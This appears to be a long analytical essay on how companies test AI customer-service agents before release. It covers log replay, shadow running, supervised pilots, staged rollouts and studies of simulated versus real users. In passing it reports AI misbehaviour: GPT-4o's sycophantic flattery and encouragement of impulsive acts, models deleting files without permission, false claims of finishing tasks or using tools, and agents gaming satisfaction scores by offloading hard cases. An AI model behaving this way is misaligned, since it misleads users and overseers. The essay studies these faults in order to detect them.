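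Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates fell to 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the categories most closely tied to tools and multi-step work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is likely because most WildChat conversations are short. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

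Public data worked better for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic safety tests, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a Spearman correlation of 0.97). This result also supports synthetic tests, at least for comparing models. They offer two explanations for the agreement but are unsure which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general level of safety that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as hallucination, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious ones.

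Such a ranking could help a company choose which model to build on. It can't replace the company's own logs, because no public chat includes the company's refund policy or booking system, and the errors are largest where tools are involved.

### What an ordinary company could do with it

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes another way to replay real work, called "mock replay", for agents that investigate technical incidents. A new model repeats a past investigation using the recorded tool results, and the software compares its inferences and verdict with the old model's. This takes few resources and doesn't touch any live system, but it suits agents that gather evidence better than agents that act, because a recorded result is only useful if the new model would have made the same tool call.

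*Claude Code*, a third-party page about Anthropic's coding agent, describes a test of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic took real internal sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before that point, and let the new model continue. This shows whether a known fault persists. Because Anthropic chose only sessions that had gone wrong, the test doesn't measure how often the fault would occur in ordinary use, which deployment simulation tries to estimate. Only OpenAI appears to have published checks of such estimates against what happened after release, and those checks cover its own models, graded by its own model.

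They also leave out most of the traffic that resembles what a company's customer-service agent handles. The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build their products. It counted misbehaviour in single replies and did not measure whether users got the help they wanted. OpenAI says that the method could forecast any property of a model, which presumably includes whether an agent completes a customer's return, but no result in the paper tests this.

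Privacy further limits which conversations a company can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it first removed names and other identifying details. Other companies can replay only what their own terms and the law allow, and the customers who consent may not be typical. Removing identifying details can also distort the results. OpenAI suspected that doing so had inflated the count of fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 results. The problem is likely to be worse in customer service, where an agent needs a name, an email address or an order number to find the account. The company would have to replace these with invented details that match in the conversation and the test database.

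The limit to one reply matters more for a service agent than for a chatbot, because a return or a rebooking usually depends on several exchanges with the customer. In a replay, the old agent has conducted the conversation up to the last message. If the new agent would have confused the customer at the start, replaying a later message won't reveal it, because the customer in the log was responding to the old agent. Nobody answers the new agent's reply either, so if it asks for confirmation, the test ends there. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments were preliminary and counted misbehaviour in chat. The limit was less severe in their coding tests, where a single reply could contain a long chain of tool calls. DoorDash avoids the limit by turning a support transcript into a scenario for a simulated customer, who can respond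 to whatever the agent does, but this again raises the question of whether the simulated customer behaves like a real one.

A company launching its first agent has no earlier agent's conversations to replay, but many companies have years of chats and calls with human staff. These are good evidence of what customers want, but weaker evidence of how they will phrase it to a machine. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, a study from Amazon, found that people write to chatbots and human agents with significantly different grammar, politeness and range of vocabulary. They warn that a model trained only on conversations between people may handle the change of style poorly after launch, and the same concern applies to a test built from such conversations. Customers in these transcripts are also responding to the staff member's questions and authority, and may have been promised things that the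 new agent isn't allowed to offer.

Shadow running avoids some of these problems because the requests and records are current. But if staff are still answering, customers are writing to a person, and nobody responds to the agent's drafts. The company can only learn how people talk to this agent by letting some of them use it.

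## The case for requiring use by real people before full release

A customer's next message depends on the agent's last reply. If the agent asks for an order number, some customers will type it, some will send the number of a different order, and some will give up and phone instead. In a simulation, a language model chooses the response, and a replay of a recorded conversation stops before the customer responds. People who would require real use before full release think many of the faults that matter arise when customers respond to the agent, and that better scenarios can't replace observing real customers.

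*ChatBench* (2025) illustrates how much the user can change a result. When the researchers tested two models alone on free-text questions, GPT-4o beat the smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. When people used the models to answer questions, the gap shrank to as little as 5 points. A company that paid extra for GPT-4o because of the first figure would have gained much less than it expected. The researchers also used the conversations between people and models to build better simulated users, so they don't treat the result as a reason to abandon simulation.

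*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) criticises companies for still using static benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) to decide on deployment, because a result in one context may not predict behaviour in another. Tests with simulated customers are less static, but their results may not predict how the agent will behave with real customers either.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes field testing, which a company could do before public deployment. Hundreds or thousands of people would use the system in a protected test environment, in several sessions over days or weeks. Researchers would randomly assign them to conditions and record both the system's replies and what people did afterwards. A transcript alone would not show whether a customer who was told that a refund takes five days waited or disputed the charge with the bank. *Reality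 Check* is a position paper and reports no such test. It acknowledges that many people consider this kind of work slow and expensive, and that nobody has yet built the infrastructure for it.

### Paid testers and employees

Someone paid to play Mei Davis, the customer in the τ-bench task, may misread the agent, lose patience or raise her requests in an odd order. But the instruction sheet supplies her name, zip code and purchase details, while a real customer might have to look up the purchase in an old email. The participant also has little reason to check which card the refund goes to, because their own money isn't at stake.

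Employees can bring their own requests to an agent. This suited Dropbox's assistant, because the people who search a company's documents are mostly its employees, but it suits a shop's refund agent less well, because few of the staff need a refund.

### Shadow running

Shadow running is the first step that uses live traffic. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. They freeze the AI system, connect it to live clinical data and hide its predictions from clinicians. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. A silent trial shows how accurate the system is on current patients, whether the data it needs is available, and whether its output arrives in time to be useful. A shop could use shadow running to learn how often the order lookup times out on a Monday morning, or how many customers want something the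 agent has no tool for.

The method works well in pathology because a tissue sample doesn't react to a prediction, but a customer does react to a reply. Let h be the conversation so far, b the reply that a staff member sent, and a the reply that the shadow agent drafted. The log contains one draw from

P(next message | h, b),

but the company wants to know

P(next message | h, a).

The log is a fair guide to how the customer would have responded to the agent only if the two replies amount to the same thing. Suppose a staff member tells Davis that she can have the return or the exchange but not both, while the agent's draft just confirms the return. Davis chooses the return. The agent's next draft will look competent because the staff member has already explained the choice that the agent left out. A longer shadow run wouldn't fix this, because customers would still be responding to staff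 rather than to the agent.

Singapore General Hospital tried a variant with a chatbot that advises on patients before surgery. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors made their clinical decisions as usual before typing their questions into the chatbot and reading its answers. This shows how real users phrase their questions, but it can't show whether a wrong answer would have changed a decision, since the decisions had already been made.

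### Pilots in which staff supervise the agent

In the next stage, customers receive the agent's replies, but staff approve them first. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech did this. T-Tech first logged what its support staff clicked and wrote, and trained a model to predict the next action. The model then worked alongside staff and could carry out harmless steps by itself, but a person had to approve critical ones, such as sending a message or ending a chat.

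T-Tech staff accepted 87% of the agent's clicks and 92% of its transfers, but only 51% of its messages. If the agent had written to customers unsupervised, it would have sent many messages that staff would have changed. However, Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 rejections and found that 37% came down to personal preference or optional steps rather than mistakes by the model. Shadow running has the same problem when evaluators score an agent by whether it did what staff did, because there is often more than one good reply.

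T-Tech used the approvals to decide when the agent could act alone. A second model, the critic, estimates the probability c(s, a) that action a is correct in situation s. The system carries out a critical action only if

c(s, a) ≥ τ,

and otherwise passes it to a person. T-Tech sets the threshold τ so that staff would have accepted a target share of the actions it lets through, for example 90%. At first a person still checked every case before it closed. In a live comparison with about 15,000 customers per group, staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, and 45% of sessions needed no staff at all. Reviewers who didn't know which system had handled a case found no significant difference in how correctly it was resolved.

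Having staff approve each draft protects customers, but it also limits what a pilot can show. If staff rewrite half the messages, customers are reacting to the staff and the agent together. Staff who have approved two hundred good drafts may also read the next one less carefully.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of looser supervision on Alibaba's Taobao shopping platform in August 2024, with 647 support workers. About half supervised an agent that handled standard requests, and took over when an algorithm flagged a problem or they noticed one. The others handled every chat themselves. On standard requests, chats in the supervised group were 16.8% shorter and customers were about as likely to make contact again within seven days, but ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

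The researchers then matched the chats that the agent had handled with similar chats handled entirely by people:

| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |
| Algorithm flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Algorithm flagged frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
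| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | −0.52 |

The first row is good evidence for testing with real people. Customers rated chats that the agent finished alone much lower than others, even though they came back no more often. A test of task success would probably have passed most of these chats. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's style of communication lowered the ratings. The third row is harder to interpret. The algorithm picked out those chats because the customers were frustrated, and matching can't guarantee that customers in the comparison chats were equally frustrated, so some of the drop in ratings may reflect that frustration rather than how staff handled the chats.

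### A small share of customers, then more

An A/B test in which the agent replies unsupervised shows how customers respond to the agent itself, and random assignment provides a similar group for comparison. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, released each version of its card-delivery agent to 1% of traffic before raising the share. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* reports that this agent gained 37 points in a satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. The share of customers who finished without needing a human rose by 29 points.

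These gains depend on what the agent replaced. The baseline version could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff. As with simulated tests, an improvement over the baseline doesn't mean the agent is good enough. Nubank's debt-management agent scored 40 points higher in satisfaction than its control but still 23.6 points below expert staff.

The Nubank researchers warn that an agent can raise its satisfaction score without improving, by passing difficult cases to staff and keeping the easy ones. A company therefore has to look at satisfaction together with the share of cases the agent resolves.

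Nubank also shows how simulation and live tests can work together. In *Screen Before You Serve*, the bank tried 29 configurations of its card-management agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it selected failed to retrieve status information properly in 35% of simulated conversations, compared with 2% for the model already in use. Engineers revised its instructions before any customer used it. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without human help rose by 8.8 points, while satisfaction did not change significantly (−1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to 1.6).

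A small trial will miss rare faults. If a shop has 10,000 chats a day and opens its agent to 1% of them, a fault that affects one chat in 1,000 will turn up about once every ten days. After full release it will turn up about ten times a day. The later stages of a rollout are therefore still tests, and the company has to be able to reverse them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, recommends testing both the monitoring and the rollback before full deployment.

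### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on real users before releasing it, but still had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that new versions went through offline tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests that could block a launch, and hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test of the update with a small share of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how much they used the product.

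The offline results were generally good, and so were the A/B test results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

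The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, so it had to weigh good numbers against the testers' impressions, and it went with the numbers.

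The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

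Thumbs-up data failed to reveal the fault, partly because people tend to like agreement. A thumb rating records how an answer felt at the time, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it relied too much on short-term feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person asks the question and rates the answer.

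OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It then treated users' approval in the A/B test as evidence that the model was better, even though it had trained the model partly to earn that approval. A good result showed that the training had worked, but was little independent evidence that the model was good for users.

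Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 that August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if a flattering model harmed all of them, the average rating would barely change.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the previous version, which OpenAI had just restored. An A/B test comparing the new version with that one couldn't reveal the flattery they shared.

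OpenAI can now block a launch over problems such as sycophancy and hallucination on testers' judgement alone, even if the A/B test looks good. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, started measuring sycophancy in live traffic, and planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers try the model and give feedback before release. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's report that in early A/B tests of one GPT-5 model, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

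Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's account, considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. This is right about the update, but Lambert points out that models often seem odd and that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them. A company that stopped for every misgiving would release very little. To check the testers' impression, OpenAI could have delayed the update long enough to count how often it flattered users compared with earlier models.

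The episode is strong evidence against relying on live metrics alone, but weaker evidence against live use, because users exposed the fault within two days. It also shows why rollout speed matters. OpenAI went from first release to full release in about a day, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so most of the people who discovered the problem did so too late for a slower rollout to spare others.

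### When a pilot counts as evidence

The company has to choose which outcomes it will judge the agent by before it sees the results. Alibaba's trial was a success by chat duration, neutral by repeat contacts and a failure by customer ratings, so anyone choosing afterwards could have picked the result they preferred. Alibaba extended the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which left little time to act on the fall in ratings.

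The company also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for limited rollouts, and *RAGOps* (2025), a guide to running systems that answer from documents, calls for thresholds on the main metrics. A shop might suspend refunds after a single payment to the wrong account, and end the pilot if repeat contacts exceed those in the comparison group by three points after 2,000 chats. The company should also fix the length of the trial in advance, because a team that checks every day and stops at the first good result will often be misled by chance. T-Tech automated part of this by having the system return a type of request to staff approval if its results cross a limit, while other types continue as before.

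The people in the pilot and the requests they make should be similar to those the agent will encounter after release. Alibaba's agent received only standard requests, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, so its results are a poor guide to how it would handle the rest. Volunteers for an early version are likely to be more interested in AI, and more patient with it, than most customers.

A human has to take over early enough to help. At Alibaba, the algorithm usually flagged frustration late in the chat. When workers took over after these flags, they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Workers who took over on their own initiative did so much earlier, and their chats went better. A company should also count handovers as an outcome, because an agent that hands over half its chats may be safe but not worth using.

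Finally, the company has to find out what happened to the customer. An agent that promises a refund against the policy will get a good rating that day and a complaint when the money doesn't arrive. Surveys are also a weak check because few customers answer them. Only 17% of the chats in Alibaba's data had a rating. Repeat contacts and the records cover everyone, if the company waits long enough. If refunds take ten days, counting repeat contacts for only seven days will miss most of the complaints about refunds that never came.

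### The objection that pilots experiment on customers

*Screen Before You Serve* warns that live experiments expose customers to failures that can erode their trust. Supporters of pilots reply that a full release exposes far more people, usually without a comparison group. If an agent mishandles 5% of chats at a shop that gets 10,000 a day, a pilot covering 1% of chats would lead to about five mishandled chats a day, and a full release to about 500. This is a good argument for a pilot over an immediate full release, but a company should still find what failures it can in simulation first, as Nubank did.

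Schwartz and colleagues would apply the rules for research on human subjects to field tests. Consent is easiest to obtain from paid testers, and OpenAI's alpha phase also relies on people who choose to take part. Customers in an ordinary A/B test often don't know they are in one. A company can tell them they are talking to a new AI agent and offer a person instead, but customers who choose the agent may differ from those who choose the person. The Singapore hospital's research office decided the chatbot study didn't need ethical approval because it was a quality assessment. That exemption is easier to defend when staff have already made their decisions than when the chatbot's answers can affect a patient.

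Supervision and reversible actions reduce the harm a pilot can do. Nubank's agents make no irrevocable decisions about credit, debt or limits, and customers can contest the agents' decisions. The bank also builds its tools so that an accidental second call has no further effect, so an agent that retries a request doesn't send two cards. A shop could hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel the wrong ones. These measures don't answer Rosenthal's objection that a company can't take back what an agent has already told someone. For example, OpenAI could restore an earlier model but not undo the conversations people had already had with the new one.

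## Do simulated users predict how real people fare?

A pilot shows how customers respond to an agent, but it takes time, and some customers get bad service. A company could avoid much of the delay and bad service if its agent made the same mistakes with simulated users as with real people. Three research groups have checked whether this happens by giving people the instructions that a simulated user would normally get. Two used τ-bench, the benchmark with the Mei Davis task, and the third tested medical advice.

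### Eighteen shop tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different customers, starting with ones played by AI models. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If a company required 70% for release, its choice between these two models would have decided whether it released the agent. Some of the difference may be chance, since each figure varied by about three percentage points from run to run, and the researchers can't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training.

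To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o playing both the customer and the agent. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how many runs succeeded (none to five) and picked three from each level, 18 in all. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks, using a chat window. The researchers had removed names and personality notes from the instructions so that people would write as they normally do.

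The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with US participants. The comparable rate with simulated customers, on the same 18 tasks, was 50.0%. That rate is exactly half because the researchers took equal numbers of tasks from each level. The 67% to 76% range comes from the full set of tasks, which has a larger share of easy ones.

A gap of about five points sounds harmless, but it hides bigger errors that point in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues measured these with the expected calibration error, or ECE, which compares the two success rates at each level of difficulty:

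ECE = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + …

Here h_i is the success rate with people on tasks at level i, s_i is the rate with simulated users, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose half of a shop's test tasks are easy and half are hard. Its agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones with simulated customers, and on 75% and 35% with real customers. Both averages are 55%, so the calibration gap is zero. The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 15 points, because it averages absolute differences, which can't cancel.

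For US participants, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. On tasks it had passed in three of the five runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

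### How much of that gap is luck

Five runs are too few to measure how hard a task is. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task will land in the "0%" level. In a second set of runs with the same simulator, the agent will do better on the tasks in that level, because some of them landed there by chance. For the same reason, it will do worse on the tasks it passed in all five runs.

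This effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Tasks that failed all five runs would then succeed about 14% of the time on a rerun with the same simulator. That would account for nearly half of the 30.8-point gap at the lowest level, and for more than half if the tasks were easier overall, as they are in the full retail set. Tasks that passed three of the five runs would succeed about 57% of the time, so luck would explain only about 3 of the 21 points at that level. The finding that simulation overstates the agent's success on middling tasks is therefore better supported than the finding that it understates the agent's success on hard ones, though each level has only three tasks.

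When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But by the same arithmetic, and on the assumption above, about 11 would also have moved if they had rerun the tasks with the simulator unchanged.

Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting tasks on one set of runs and measuring success on another. It also helps to know the ECE between two groups of people, since noise alone will keep it above zero. Zhou and colleagues in effect did both. They sorted tasks by average success across 31 simulators and compared separate batches of participants with one another, which gave an ECE of 8.1 points. A simulator can't be expected to get an ECE much lower than that.

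### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and background. In the United States, they compared self-described White speakers of Standard American English with self-described Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent's success rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
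| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated success rate of 50% was almost exactly right, on average, for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the two dialect groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The figure for older AAVE speakers comes from only 22 people.

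The study doesn't show why the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. Race and dialect coincide completely in this sample, so their effects can't be separated. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length and took about the same number of turns. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with the other group, which is one clue to the cause.

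The researchers tried to improve the simulator by giving it a first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The agent's success rate with these simulated Indian customers was 55.6%, further from the 46.2% with real Indian participants than the rate with the default simulator. Yet the ECE fell by 7.9 points for India, while it rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Much of this could be noise, since the researchers sorted the tasks again each time. These results give a company no good reason to think that giving a simulator a name and a city can replace recruiting real people from the country concerned.

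### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, built on GPT-5.2. Their 451 US-based participants covered all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with three people on each task. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, at a rate of up to 77.8%. Both figures come from τ-bench's automatic grader, and the participants often disagreed with its grades.

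The 77.8% is the highest of many results, so it exaggerates the usual gap. But the researchers kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role properly. This probably removed some people who had misread their instructions, and real customers aren't screened this way, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

People and models behaved differently as customers. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a zip code and, if the customer has it, the order number. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns,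 while the person needed eight.

Simulated users and people also reacted differently when something went wrong. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, a participant typed "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, then asked the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip. Across all conversations, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%, while people used more accusing language. These counts come from matching words in every message, including those that didn't follow a mistake, so they describe general habits better than reactions to errors.

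Zhou and colleagues say that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode". This is plausible, because an agent that receives all the details at the start never has to ask for them. But their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and some of their results complicate the explanation. A simulated customer can apparently sound unlike a real one and still give roughly the right success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the least human-like simulators, ranking 28th of 31 on the study's combined index of behaviour, outcomes and ratings, yet its ECE was 8.1 points, the same as the ECE between batches of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index score but a higher ECE, at 11.9 points.

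A simulated user can also score well on behaviour and still have serious defects. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as an instruction to approve broken work. The behavioural measure from the τ-bench study did not reliably detect any of them.

Four of the 31 simulators were small models trained specifically to imitate people or simulate users. The agent succeeded less often with each of them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so the lower success rates don't necessarily mean that the models were more realistic or demanding customers. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

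The researchers also tried to use what they had learned to improve a simulator. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration, and ran it on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer when they should have become more common. The ECE rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work. Without human conversations for comparison, the researchers would have seen a less polite, more hesitant customer and had good reason to think the change had worked.

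Training a simulator may work better than prompting one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators trained on signs of user satisfaction agreed more closely with people's ratings than prompted ones did. The simulators in that test rated conversations that people had already had, so the result doesn't show whether they would lead an agent into the same mistakes that people do.

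### Medical advice

The largest gap comes from a study in which success depended on what people did with the answer. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

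Given the full scenario, the models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out information that the model needed. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many people didn't use that information. The relevant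 condition was often hard to spot, because the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only about a third of the suggestions were correct.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the simulation did capture part of the drop from 94.9%. What it didn't capture was which scenarios caused trouble. For each model, the researchers plotted people's success in the ten scenarios against simulated patients' success and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario in which simulated patients did ten points better was also one in which people did ten points better, and a slope of 0 would mean no relation. For naming conditions, the slopes were:

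- GPT-4o: −0.01 ± 0.34
- Llama 3: −0.17 ± 0.29
- Command R+: −0.01 ± 0.51

The figures for choosing a course of action were a little higher, between 0.20 and 0.33. The ranges are wide because each line covers ten scenarios, but none goes above 0.62. At least for naming conditions, a developer who used the simulation to decide which scenarios needed work would have done about as well picking them at random.

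These participants were reading about symptoms they didn't have. Someone with a real headache knows when it started without searching a page of text, and would probably try harder to get the answer right. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but think it unclear whether real users would benefit. In customer service, at least, the gap remained when participants in the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues talked to a newer agent, GPT-5.2.

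### When simulation flatters and when it understates

| Test | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| 18 retail tasks, GPT-4o as agent | 50.0% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| 165 retail and airline tasks, GPT-5.2 as agent | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% |
| Choosing a course of action in a medical scenario | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |
| Naming a relevant medical condition | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |

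The gap seems to grow with the amount of work that falls to the user. In τ-bench, an instruction sheet gives the participant the name, the zip code and the request, and the agent makes the change in the database. In the medical study, the participant has to decide which facts matter, recognise the right suggestion among several, and write it down. The tests differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Seshadri and colleagues found something similar within a single test. They read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and the user was to blame for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. A team that works through its simulated failures will mostly find faults in how the agent carries out requests, and will see fewer cases in which a customer gave a wrong detail that a better agent would have noticed.

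By this reasoning, simulation should be most misleading for agents that advise, coach or troubleshoot, because the customer has to act on what the agent says. It should be less misleading for an agent that looks up an order and reports where the parcel is.

Simulation can also make an agent look worse than it is. A weak simulator can do this by playing the customer badly, as the four specialised models apparently did. A capable one may do it on hard tasks by failing in the same way every time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model in the medical study, simulated patients chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none. People vary far more. Dou and colleagues had 34 pairs of participants who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in about a third of those pairs only one person reached the right answer. If a simulated customer always misreads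 an ambiguous instruction, the agent scores 0% on that task, even though some real people will read the instruction correctly or correct the agent's mistakes. On tasks that the simulator always gets right, the agent scores 100%, even though some real people will fail. This would produce the pattern that Seshadri and colleagues report, in which simulated scores are too low at the bottom of the range and too high further up, even after some allowance for noisy sorting. The average gap between simulated and real results would then depend on the mix of tasks, so a company can't correct its own score by subtracting the gap found in one of these studies.

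A developer could run some of its own tests with people instead of simulated users. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a smaller set of tasks that covers every area and includes both easy and hard ones. The developer can also use the results to correct the simulated scores.

### Whether the ranking of agents survives

Defenders of simulation can accept all of this, because a test that flatters every agent can still put them in the right order. Write s for an agent's success with simulated users and g for its calibration gap, so that its success with people is s − g. If version A beats version B in simulation, it will also do so with people as long as

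s_A − s_B > g_A − g_B.

Simulated scores can be far from real ones and still rank two versions correctly, as long as the gaps for the two versions don't differ by more than their scores do. That condition is hard to meet when the scores are close. Suppose version A scores 82% in simulation and version B scores 78%. A relies on customers to supply the details, while B asks for them. Simulated customers supply everything, so B's questions don't raise its score. With real customers who type three words at a time, A might lose 14 points and B only 8, which would put B ahead by 70% to 68%.

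Neither τ-bench study can show how often this happens, because each had people talk to only one agent. The best evidence for the defence is still the fairly close correlation between simulated and human ratings in *SimulatorArena*. But its participants gave most of the document-writing assistants similar ratings, and rated only two small models, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium, clearly lower. A simulator could produce much of that correlation just by rating those two models lower than the rest.

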